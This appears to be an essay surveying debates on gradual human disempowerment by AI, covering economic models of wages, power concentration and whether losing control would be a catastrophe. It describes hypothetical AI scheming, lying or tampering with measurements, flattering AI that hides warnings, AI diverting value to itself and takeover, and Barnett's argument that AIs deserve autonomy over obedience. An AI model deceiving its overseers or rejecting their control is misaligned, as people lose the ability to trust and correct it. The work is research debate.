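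Duvenaud's monkey analogy assumes the lasting disadvantage that Greenblatt denies. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output. That is probably too low, since farming alone accounts for around 4%, but either share would shrink quickly if AI multiplied output and land stayed affordable. In Duvenaud's analogy, the monkeys lose because their land becomes unaffordable.

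### Warnings, votes and treaties

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the big AI companies, could lose control by accident. They would want truthful AI and could get it, and they would learn from it where events were heading. There are only a few dozen of these people, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheats can expect to lose the others' cooperation. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about organisations. Before directors hand their company to an AI, they can ask it whether they will still control the company in ten years. If the honest answer is no, even directors who care only about their own power have a reason to refuse.

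Roger also expects democratic politics to help. If people were going hungry while the economy built monuments to AI, a politician who promised to stop this would easily win support.

The co-author who answered Roger doubted that the harm would look like that, and expected much of it to come from companies keeping up with one another, which no single chief executive could stop. Politicians already tolerate bad outcomes when their parties and opponents give them reasons to. A politician can win by opposing harm only if voters recognise the harm and their votes still count.

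A warning is also of limited use to people who can't act on it together. Mowshowitz asks how people who can't agree to pause AI development would agree to limit AI's use, which he considers far harder. Duvenaud thinks people might be fine if coordinating is easy enough, but might otherwise "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". He isn't certain whether coordination gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might settle an arms race, or they might invent new ways to commit their countries to threats. A country with weaker AI might also refuse a treaty too complicated for it to trust.

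Davidson, arguing against his own position, describes how a treaty could fail. Before two countries can rely on each other's AI, each needs to inspect the other's training data and code for anything hidden. An AI would do the inspecting, but neither country would admit the other's AI for fear that it would pass secrets back to its own country. Each AI would have to be checked before it could be used to check the other.

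Good advice also helps only if someone is willing to take it. One participant in the LessWrong exchange proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that serves its users' preferences will not supply wisdom the users lack. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and on this account they would all have warned against them. He could have ignored an AI adviser too. People who dislike what an honest AI tells them can also switch to one that flatters them.

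How much this weakens the critics' case depends on what the advice is for. An investor who listens to her AI can protect her savings even if her neighbours ignore theirs, but a treaty to stop an arms race can fail because half the governments ignored their advisers. Aligned advice is therefore better at helping a careful minority keep its wealth than at stopping a race, and if only that minority did well, power would again be concentrated.

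### When institutions have AI of their own

Kulveit considers what would happen if everyone had a personal AI representative that served them faithfully. For the sake of argument, he divides the world's present agency, meaning the capacity to pursue goals, into 60% for individual people, 20% for corporations and 20% for states. Individuals' share would rise if only they got representatives, but corporations and states would surely get them too, and could pay for better ones.

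Someone who sues a large company today probably faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a person can occasionally outwit them. Kulveit doubts that a cheap personal model could do the same against the most powerful model a corporation can buy. Even if every model were equally capable, the company's copies would all work towards one goal and share what they knew, while a million people's personal representatives would serve clients who wanted different things. AI would also remove a handicap of large organisations, whose thinking is now scattered across many employees who lose information and get in each other's way.

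The percentages are illustrative, and no conclusion depends on their exact size. Critics can also object to counting corporations as a separate group. Greenblatt points out that a company's stated purpose is to benefit its shareholders. If it does, the corporate 20% already belongs to people, and Kulveit's argument shows power moving from those who own little to those who own a lot. Kulveit answers that the people nominally in charge often serve the organisation more than they direct it. A chief executive gets money and status for keeping the company growing, and comes to believe sincerely in growth.

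Kulveit applies the same reasoning to governments. If a government's AI works for the state rather than any official, officials end up approving whatever it prepares, and no person has much real power. If it works for the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. The second question is harder to answer when those purposes are clear and agreed than when rival factions are rewriting them.

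Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help a little, but doesn't think they would be enough without a state designed to strengthen its citizens.

### The story the critics asked for

Roger asked the paper's defenders for one concrete story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible. It should start in a world like this one, where AI seldom lies to its owners and has no strong property rights, and no world war is under way. It should end with AI systems spreading through space in pursuit of values that no human holds, while the remaining people starve and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician is in control. Roger thought the starting point itself might not hold. He gave roughly a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them, and a further 10% chance that it would lie or tamper with measurements despite some effort to prevent it.

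Duvenaud sketched a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want the AI's constitution to put world peace first and others want it to put the nation first, so it ends up a muddle of both. Factions compete to edit the constitution, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of "some particular power structure" while everyone else is permanently marginalised. The sketch is believable, but it doesn't rule out that a faction runs the power structure, which would make this a case of power concentration.

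The most detailed attempts are Davidson's own. In the first, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, selling AI that doesn't seek power but has wasteful aims. The AI gives each user a little of what they want and diverts more than 99% of the value to itself. Anyone who refuses to use it falls behind, and people adopt beliefs that excuse the arrangement, such as that AI deserves to inherit the world. Humans lose control through competition, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the AI is misaligned. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for so long, because millions of AI systems would be researching alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably fix the remaining misalignment, and if they were badly aligned, the danger would be a takeover. He allows that the scenario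 might still be plausible if alignment got harder as AI became more capable.

In the second, developers have solved alignment and know how to build truthful AI, but customers prefer to hear that they are right. Truthful systems also embarrass the companies that make them. The companies stop selling them and eventually stop using them internally, because that would mean admitting that the AI they sell is not truthful. When disaster approaches, no AI gives a warning. The few people who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth and are outnumbered in any vote on how to use the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he thought AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere. He also thought employees would have strong reasons to keep an honest model for themselves.

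No reply in the exchange meets all of Roger's conditions. Davidson's second story comes closest, but nobody starves in it, and he finds it hard to believe that people would fail to see their own deaths coming. Whether the AI in that story is aligned also depends on the definition. Kulveit counts an AI as aligned if it "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. The flattering AI meets that definition because its developer chose flattery, but it wouldn't meet one that required AI to serve its users' real interests. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. But Davidson says that even on Kulveit's definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so they also disagree about how strong competitive pressure would be and how well people would resist it.

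### What each diagnosis recommends

If misalignment is the real danger, the work is mostly technical and consists of making AI honest and checking that it is. Duvenaud accepts that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the misalignment problem, and that AI aligned to a person or an organisation would at some point start working on it for them.

Addressing power concentration requires rules about who controls the most capable systems and who owns the firms that use them. Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the proceeds, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. Kulveit objects that property depends on a state willing to enforce it. If their investments were stolen, people who lived entirely on the returns would have no wages to fall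 back on, unlike workers who lose their savings.

If everyone, including owners, stands to lose control, spreading ownership isn't enough. Governments would have to weaken the competition itself, through treaties and through limits on what firms and armies may automate.

A remedy for one danger can make another worse. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly would remove the problem of misalignment but would also be very useful to a would-be dictator. A single worldwide AI project would end the race between developers but give enormous power to whoever ran it. Laws that keep people in charge of decisions would preserve some human influence, but Davidson thinks insisting on them would be a mistake once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned. Davidson compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions.

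The diagnosis also affects how urgent the work is. Davidson would work on takeovers and coups now, because by the time one is visible it may be too late to stop. He would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people could watch it unfolding and use better AI to respond. Duvenaud, too, calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" as a field, and thinks research on sudden betrayal by AI still needs more money. But waiting is safe only if people can still respond later, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that ability.

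## The case that people stay needed and societies adapt

Other critics doubt that people would lose the ability to respond. Some are economists, who argue that employers would still need workers. Others study how societies adopt new technology, and expect people to slow, control or fight it. The economic arguments bear directly on Kulveit and colleagues' account of implicit steering, in which people have influence because institutions can't do without them. To have that influence, people must not only have jobs but also be costly for employers to replace.

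### New tasks

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults still have jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain this by treating production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either workers or capital (machines and software). Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Automation moves some of these tasks from workers to capital, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Meanwhile, technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings workers back into production (the reinstatement effect).

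In the simplest version of the model, each task takes a fixed share of spending, and workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they do:

labour share = N − I

In a model where machines do the older tasks and people do the newer ones, workers who do 60 out of 100 tasks receive 60% of income. Automating ten of those tasks cuts their share to 50%. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old ones that machines did, the share returns to 60%.

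A firm's total wages equal the labour share multiplied by the value the firm adds. Suppose a factory adds £1 million of value and pays £600,000 of it to its workers. If automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 50%, the factory must add £1.2 million to keep total wages the same. A machine only slightly better than the workers it replaced might raise the value added to £1.05 million, and wages would then fall to £525,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore reject the common view that raising productivity must also raise demand for labour.

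Nineteenth-century mechanisation created new tasks for machinists, engineers, conductors and managers, and computers created them for programmers and security specialists. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. But their model does not guarantee that new tasks will keep pace with displacement, and they estimate that in the three decades before 2019 displacement sped up while the creation of new tasks weakened considerably.

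The model also assumes that people have an advantage in the newest tasks. They did in programming in 1960, when no computer could program itself. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that people would keep this advantage over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They argue that new jobs only recombine small mental tasks that people have always done. A prompt engineer, for example, chooses a goal for the output, writes an instruction, reads and judges the result, and decides whether to try again. An AI that could already do these tasks could take the new job as soon as someone invented it.

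So this argument gets weaker as AI improves. Even Acemoglu doesn't rely on new tasks appearing by themselves. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an interview on the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, he argues for developing AI that creates new tasks for people and warns that present incentives push AI towards automation.

### A job at three dollars an hour

A second argument applies even if AI is better than people at everything. Computing power is limited, so its owners should use it where it is worth most and leave other work to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain why a country gains from trading with a less productive one. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which AI is to people as people are to ants. People might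 still gain from trading with ants, because people's time has other uses.

Suppose that in one hour a computer can do either drug research worth $30 or the bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours. Using it for bookkeeping then costs $3 of lost research for every hour of human work it replaces. A bookkeeper who asks for $2 an hour will find a job, since hiring her frees the computer for research, but nobody will pay her more than $3. That comes to $120 for a forty-hour week, which wouldn't cover the rent in most rich cities. In a country with a minimum wage of $10 an hour, she wouldn't be hired at all.

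The ceiling on her hourly pay could be higher than this, because it equals the price of computing multiplied by the amount of computing needed to replace an hour of her work. If new discoveries made an hour of the computer's time worth $3,000, employers might pay her up to $300. But if firms built so many computers that another hour of their research was worth only $10, the ceiling would fall to $1. Comparative advantage implies that some trade between people and AI is worthwhile, but not that people could live on what they earn from it.

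It does even less for their influence, because if bookkeepers earning $2.90 an hour went on strike, their employers could replace them with the computer for ten cents an hour more.

### Bottlenecks

People are in a much stronger position while AI still can't do some essential task. If building a house takes ten equally expensive tasks and AI learns to do nine of them for almost nothing, the house will cost about a tenth as much, and nearly all of the price will go to whoever does the tenth task. If cheap houses bring in many more orders, those workers could become very well paid.

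Their success would attract competition from the people who used to do the other nine tasks. In one example from Korinek and Suh, an economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and no task can easily make up for a shortage of another. As machines learn to do more of the tasks, wages rise to nearly seven times their level without automation, peaking when machines can do about 83% of the tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen about 85% from that peak. Only people can do the remaining 9%, but so many are available that their labour is no longer scarce.

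More capital would delay the fall in wages. With a hundred times as much capital as labour, workers would remain scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. As AI improves, the bottleneck argument can seem stronger for years before it fails, so rising pay among people who work alongside AI would be poor evidence that their pay was safe.

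### When the customer wants a person

For some work, customers pay to have a human do it. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to a paper by Restrepo, gives the example of sport, where spectators value human struggle and achievement. People still watch sprinters even though cars have been faster for over a century.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) thinks the human touch matters less in work such as therapy and medicine. He imagines an AI therapist that emulates the best in the world, never gets tired and is available at any time. He also asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Medicine differs from sport because a doctor's effort is mainly a way of getting the patient well, while a runner's effort is what spectators come to see. Teaching and nursing are somewhere in between.

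Society could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call roles such as judge, priest or lawmaker "nostalgic jobs" if people might keep them after machines could fill them. They find that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce, and wages growing, even if full automation were possible. A law that only a person may sentence a defendant would reserve that work for people even if AI could do it well. But such a law might become hard to defend if AI judges turned out to be much fairer, and a congregation might one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

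If everyone with money always spent a fifth of it on services that only people could provide, workers would receive around a fifth of all income, however cheap everything else became. Of the economic arguments, this one depends least on the limits of AI. Thompson and colleagues note that people do shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. But workers would depend on the tastes of whoever owned the machines, and some would have little bargaining power. Entertainers, for example, would gain much less from striking than power-station engineers, because it is easier to go without entertainment than electricity.

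### Wages when AI can do everything

Restrepo asks what happens if AI can do every kind of work given enough computing, including physical work through machines it controls, and the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck tasks, which have to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which don't. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too. He concludes that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. This seems to contradict Ricardo, who is often taken to imply that each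 side should specialise. But if people alone delivered goods while AI made them, goods would pile up in warehouses as computing grew, and delivery would become so valuable that it was worth using computing for that too.

If every task is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with a very simple form:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers together earn A × H, which is H ÷ (Q + H) of all income. As Q grows, that share approaches zero, even though wages don't fall. The supplementary work that AI leaves to people doesn't change this, because its pay also stays below the cost of the computing that could do it.

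How soon workers' share of income would fall is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, so computing would have to grow 8,000-fold before workers' share fell to half. At the higher estimate, it would have to grow eight million-fold.

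Restrepo also derives a more cheerful result, that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce, so an efficient economy wouldn't keep them in jobs where they added less than that. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land or energy, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

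Korinek and Suh, by contrast, find that wages collapse under full automation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages under full automation equal wages with no automation, and they collapse from a peak in between, when people have plenty of machines to work with but machines can't yet replace them. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so they could lose a lot without falling below Restrepo's minimum. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

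Korinek and Suh simulate four possible paths:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, so some are always left | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
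| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Sudden wave | Many tasks soon, followed by a long tail that machines can't do or society won't let them do | They collapse, then start to grow again after about nine years |

The blogger lydianottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in Kulveit and colleagues' paper follows the baseline AGI scenario. That scenario assumes that the tasks people can do have some maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh justify this by noting that the brain has finite computing capacity. The assumption is reasonable as a claim about what machines could do, but laws and customs might still reserve some tasks for people.

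Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add minerals in fixed supply to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. But AI that automated research could raise the productivity of everything, including labour, and so raise wages. Korinek and Suh model the two effects separately and leave open which would be larger.

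In Restrepo's equation, people keep good wages while their share of income disappears, which is relative disempowerment. Rising prices for land and energy could make it absolute. Even his more comfortable outcome removes the leverage people get from being needed. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". He suggests sharing the returns on computing through a universal income or treating computing as a public resource.

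### Slow adoption and human control

New tasks, comparative advantage and bottlenecks all protect people less as AI gets better and cheaper. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put more weight on limits outside AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that its effects depend on how people choose to use it. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

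They argue that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, a few people try them, and eventually organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Caution slows adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

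*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, contrasts how many people use AI with how much of their work they do with it. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The figure was higher in May 2026, at 6.3%, but most work was still done without AI.

Cost can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than AI for decades at some visual tasks it can already do, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. At that rate, a system that costs a thousand times as much as a worker would take ten years to become as cheap as the worker, and one that costs a million times as much would take twenty. Falling costs aren't guaranteed. Annual gains in microprocessor performance dropped from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though between 2014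 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have.

Slow adoption gives people longer to notice and respond to gradual disempowerment, but on its own it is a weak answer, because a process that takes fifty years can still end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control answers the concern more directly. They expect a growing part of people's jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it, with the help of audits, limits on what systems can access and automatic shut-offs. They also expect firms to want this oversight, because a system that nobody controls makes expensive mistakes.

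Kulveit and colleagues predict nearly the opposite, that oversight will be a competitive disadvantage. Each prediction is plausible for a different kind of harm. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent orders rotten timber, the firm loses money and fixes the agent. The firm has no such reason to act if the agent saves money in a way that helps eliminate the town's jobs.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood it. They mean the view to hold even if AI starts to improve itself, so AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't refute it. In June 2026, they were still presenting AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence" in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

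Parts of the thesis do depend on what AI can do. The original essay predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI that was far more persuasive could undermine the voters and regulators who are supposed to control it. The comparison with electricity may also be misleading. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that arriving gradually doesn't show AI is like earlier technologies. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factory, train the staff or write the safety case, but a sufficiently capable AI might do all three and so speed up its own adoption.

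### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička, cited earlier for the objection that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, explains how that opposition might arise. People respond to what they believe about a technology, and even false beliefs can have effects. A solvent bank can fail because its customers think it is about to. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a round of layoffs, it may turn against AI even if bad management was the cause.

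Beliefs can then turn into organised conflict. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, facing a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers who broke machines in the 1810s. Restrepo's model suggests that such a movement would be most likely if automation is held back by a missing algorithm, because wages can drop suddenly when someone finds it. If the obstacle is a shortage of computing, wages adjust gradually.

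Psychology could also add to the conflict. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom want to win it back. If an assistant kept steering its user towards healthier meals, he might switch it off. Jedlička accepts that other people would become attached to their AI and defend it, so he expects societies to divide. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. Such divergence would weaken Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global, unless competition between states forced the more cautious ones to follow the rest.

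Resistance could keep people's loss of influence in check even if it reversed none of it. Suppose that each point of influence people lose would lead them to lose another 1.2 points elsewhere, so the total would grow without limit. If protest and regulation prevent 0.3 of those 1.2 points, each point lost leads to only 0.9 more, and an initial loss of one point levels off at a total of ten.

The weakness is that people need influence to resist, and they might have very little of it when displacement is worst. Jedlička partly answers this with what he calls a social singularity, a break in social life caused by the expectation of advanced AI rather than its arrival. People who act on that expectation do so while employers and governments still need them. This argument doesn't depend on AI staying limited, and alarming progress might strengthen it.

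Jedlička doesn't claim the resisters would win. A failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. The mechanisms he describes make a smooth, gradual loss less likely, but he gives no way to estimate how often they would prevent a permanent one.

### Restricting AI first or repairing the damage later

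Economists disagree about how AI will affect work. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts them and other participants in the debate into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. Some of the disagreement is about policy as much as forecasts. In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter. The economist Joshua Gans replied to each and collected the questions and replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026).

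Acemoglu asked whether the problem was superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspects that AI companies are building brittle systems that pursue whatever their training measured, sometimes in ways nobody authorised. Gans answered that an AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, as AI safety researchers have long feared. He agreed that people choose the objectives and that a few people at AI companies are imposing their choices on everyone else.

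Gans and Acemoglu disagree about what to do. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains, much as laboratories confine dangerous pathogens. Gans objects that this would prevent most of the experiments through which people have found uses for AI, and would leave the rest to a small group. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, and is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

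Acemoglu also argued that if AI is even half as important as its developers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He rejected the views that experts can be left to decide and that competition between companies, or between the United States and China, will guide AI well enough. Walls could keep people in some roles however capable AI became, but they depend on voters being willing to bear the cost when other countries build none.

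Gans's approach and Davidson's plan to leave most of this work until later both depend on people still being able to fix what goes wrong. Societies manage difficult people partly because employers can replace them. A city that wanted to take its benefits office back from AI would need clerks who remembered how to run it.

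## The case that losing control need not be a catastrophe

A person can accept that humanity will lose control of its future and still deny that this would be a disaster. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, takes this view because he counts the interests of AI systems as well as those of people. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, comes to the same conclusion because he doubts that people ever had much control over their future.

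### A peaceful decline

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) separates peaceful disempowerment from violent disempowerment. When it is peaceful, people's share of wealth, status and decision-making shrinks, perhaps to almost nothing, but nobody attacks them and they keep their legal rights. Barnett wouldn't call it peaceful if AI systems stole people's wealth or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive. So he and Kulveit's group agree that absolute disempowerment would be terrible, but disagree about relative disempowerment, in which people's share shrinks.

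Barnett complained in April 2024 that *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* used one definition of disempowerment for both a world where people receive less than 1% of income but live very well and one where they are poor and oppressed. He considers the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome. Even if people's share of the world economy fell to 1%, they would have ten times as much as they have now if the economy grew a thousandfold.

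Barnett's main historical example is the decline of Europe's landed aristocracy, which other writers use as a warning to anyone who expects to live off capital. He draws nearly the opposite lesson. Many aristocrats grew richer by investing in industry, and even those who didn't could still live well, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Industrial development also made most other people better off, and few people today think the aristocracy should have stayed in power.

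The comparison with the aristocracy's decline works only if other people gain the power that is lost, because few people would approve of that decline if the aristocracy's power had passed to machines.

### Whether anyone would gain

Barnett expects advanced AI to have a mind that matters morally, and he thinks it shouldn't make a difference what that mind is made of. Nobody calls it a catastrophe when parents raise children who will one day run the world and may reject their parents' values.

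He also asks readers to imagine genetically engineered children who exist only to serve their parents. The law protects them from abuse, but if one develops a harmless wish of her own, such as collecting paperclips, her owner may have her preferences rewritten. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks alignment researchers propose something very similar for AI. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that if AI systems had moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. If he is right and AI systems do have moral status, keeping people in charge through obedient AI would wrong those systems.

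Barnett gives two reasons to expect conscious AI. First, consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests it does something useful and might arise in machines that behave similarly. Second, acting in the real world requires perception and long-term planning, which he thinks are enough for many kinds of consciousness that matter. He also leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what counts morally is whether beings get what they want. On that view, an AI with complex, stable preferences could matter even if it felt no pleasure or pain.

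Guillaume Corlouer replied that an AI might plan well without experiencing anything, and that preferences may not matter if there is no experience behind them. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to check whether an AI has experiences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses arguments that freedom and desires could matter even in a being that felt nothing. If those arguments work, Barnett's case could rest on AIs having freedom or desires, even if they have no experiences.

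Even an AI that matters morally might be a poor choice to run the future. In a discussion on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, Will Aldred cited Christiano's distinction between an AI that can suffer and an AI whose goals it would be good to achieve. An AI could have feelings worth protecting and still fill the galaxy with something worthless. Christiano thinks an AI's goals matter more for the long-run future than whether it can suffer.

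Barnett responds by asking what people would do with the future if they kept control of it. Ben Millwood had argued for finding out whether AI systems are worthy successors before giving them power, because human values at least have the potential to be good. Barnett thought this was one-sided, since AI seems to have the same potential. People run factory farms, spend little of their money on charity, and have a long record of slavery and genocide. Millwood replied that he expects factory farming to end and humanity's good eventually to outweigh its harm, whereas a typical unaligned AI might seize power for some trivial purpose and take no interest in moral questions. They disagree about how people and AIs would behave over a very long time. We have far more evidence about people, and although it is unflattering, it doesn't show that an unfamiliar AI would behave better.

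Gradual disempowerment could also benefit nobody. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which almost all activity might end up serving "human-irrelevant goals", such as vast calculations that no person understands. If the systems doing them are tools with no desires of their own, Barnett's argument is no reason to welcome the result.

### Where impartiality leads

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary that AI Frontiers published in September 2026, argues against the moral principle itself, total utilitarianism, under which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If an AI could get far more happiness than a person from each unit of electricity, a strict total utilitarian would have a reason to give all the electricity to AI, even if people died as a result.

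The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call beings like this super-beneficiaries. According to AI Frontiers, they consider a compromise in their paper that gives these beings 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. The economy would then have to grow ten-thousandfold for people to keep what they have today.

An impartial principle that permits a peaceful transition could also recommend a violent one, which is a problem for Barnett. He avoids that conclusion partly by not being strictly impartial. He has written that he chooses to give substantial weight to people who are alive now, and he would limit AI's legal freedoms wherever it proved dangerous. These positions are sensible, but his argument relies on them, rather than on the claim that all minds count equally, to protect people.

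AI Frontiers would replace impartiality with a rule that people's concern for others should depend on how closely they are connected, as when parents care more for their own children than for strangers. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons for prolonging the human species are partial ones that come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. But he doesn't conclude that impartial reasons are mistaken. He thinks they may eventually favour humanity's end, and our descendants could then face a conflict between the two kinds of reasons with no good way to resolve it.

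Some people in the industry accept replacement. AI Frontiers reports Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. These figures are one researcher's guesses, not survey results. Barnett takes a much milder position than these professionals, since he wants people to survive and prosper.

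### Whether the peace would last

The usual reason for expecting peace is that war wastes resources. One comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* relies on the view, common among social scientists, that rational parties who can communicate and negotiate usually do better by trading than by fighting. Barnett (2024) adds in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI with legal freedoms could pursue its goals openly and would have less reason to deceive anyone, while an AI that people treat as a tool they may delete has more to gain from rebelling.

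The strength of this argument depends on how much damage the weaker side can do. Suppose AI systems want a valley where people live, and buying it would cost £40 million. Buying is cheaper than taking the valley by force if the residents could inflict £60 million of damage, but not if they could inflict only £5 million. People who have lost most of their influence are likely to be in the second situation.

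Barnett expects the law to protect people. Replying to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, he pointed out that each person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet retired people live safely on savings and pensions. Ian Turner replied by asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also asked why AI systems that invested better than people wouldn't end up owning everything.

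It is hard to say which comparison is closer. Retired people rely on the same property laws as everyone else, and AI systems might need such laws to deal with one another. But a powerful group can obey the law among its own members and break it with outsiders. In the nineteenth century the United States protected its settlers' property while breaking many of its treaties with Native American nations.

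Lukas Finnveden had a different reason to doubt that Barnett's peaceful transition would happen. People start with all the wealth, and independent AI systems would have to earn theirs. Like Davidson, he expected competition between AI copies to push their wages down to the cost of running them. If so, AI systems could not overtake people the way the middle classes overtook the aristocracy, by earning money from their work. Barnett answered that AI wages could stay higher for a while, or indefinitely if regulation made new AI systems expensive to create. If Finnveden is right, people as a group keep their wealth, and the danger is again that a few of them hold most of it.

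### Comfort without influence

Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible", offers a defence that doesn't require AI to have a mind. The essay responds to *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper imagines that AI goes well and makes the world enormously richer, but still fears a future with "not all that much that most of us can look forward to".

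Much of ordinary life supports the claim in his title. A nurse in Leeds has never set an interest rate, decided whether her country should go to war, or had a say in whether smartphones should exist. Her vote has probably never changed the result of an election. If AI made her ten times richer and cured her father's dementia, she might reasonably think she had given up very little in return.

But a group can have influence that none of its members would notice alone. The nurse's vote is one of millions that together can remove a government, and if all the nurses stopped work, ministers would have to negotiate. Kulveit's group argue that being needed has protected people. They don't claim that people steer history well, and their argument could hold even if nobody was ever in control.

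Piper objects both to what such a life would be like and to how far it would fall short of what people could have had. She thinks AI this powerful ought to let people build a world they are "actively eager to live in". If a lawyer mislays £99 million of a £100 million inheritance, the heir is £1 million richer than before but has still lost £99 million. Whether Piper is asking for the impossible is largely a question of fact about whether that better world was ever available.

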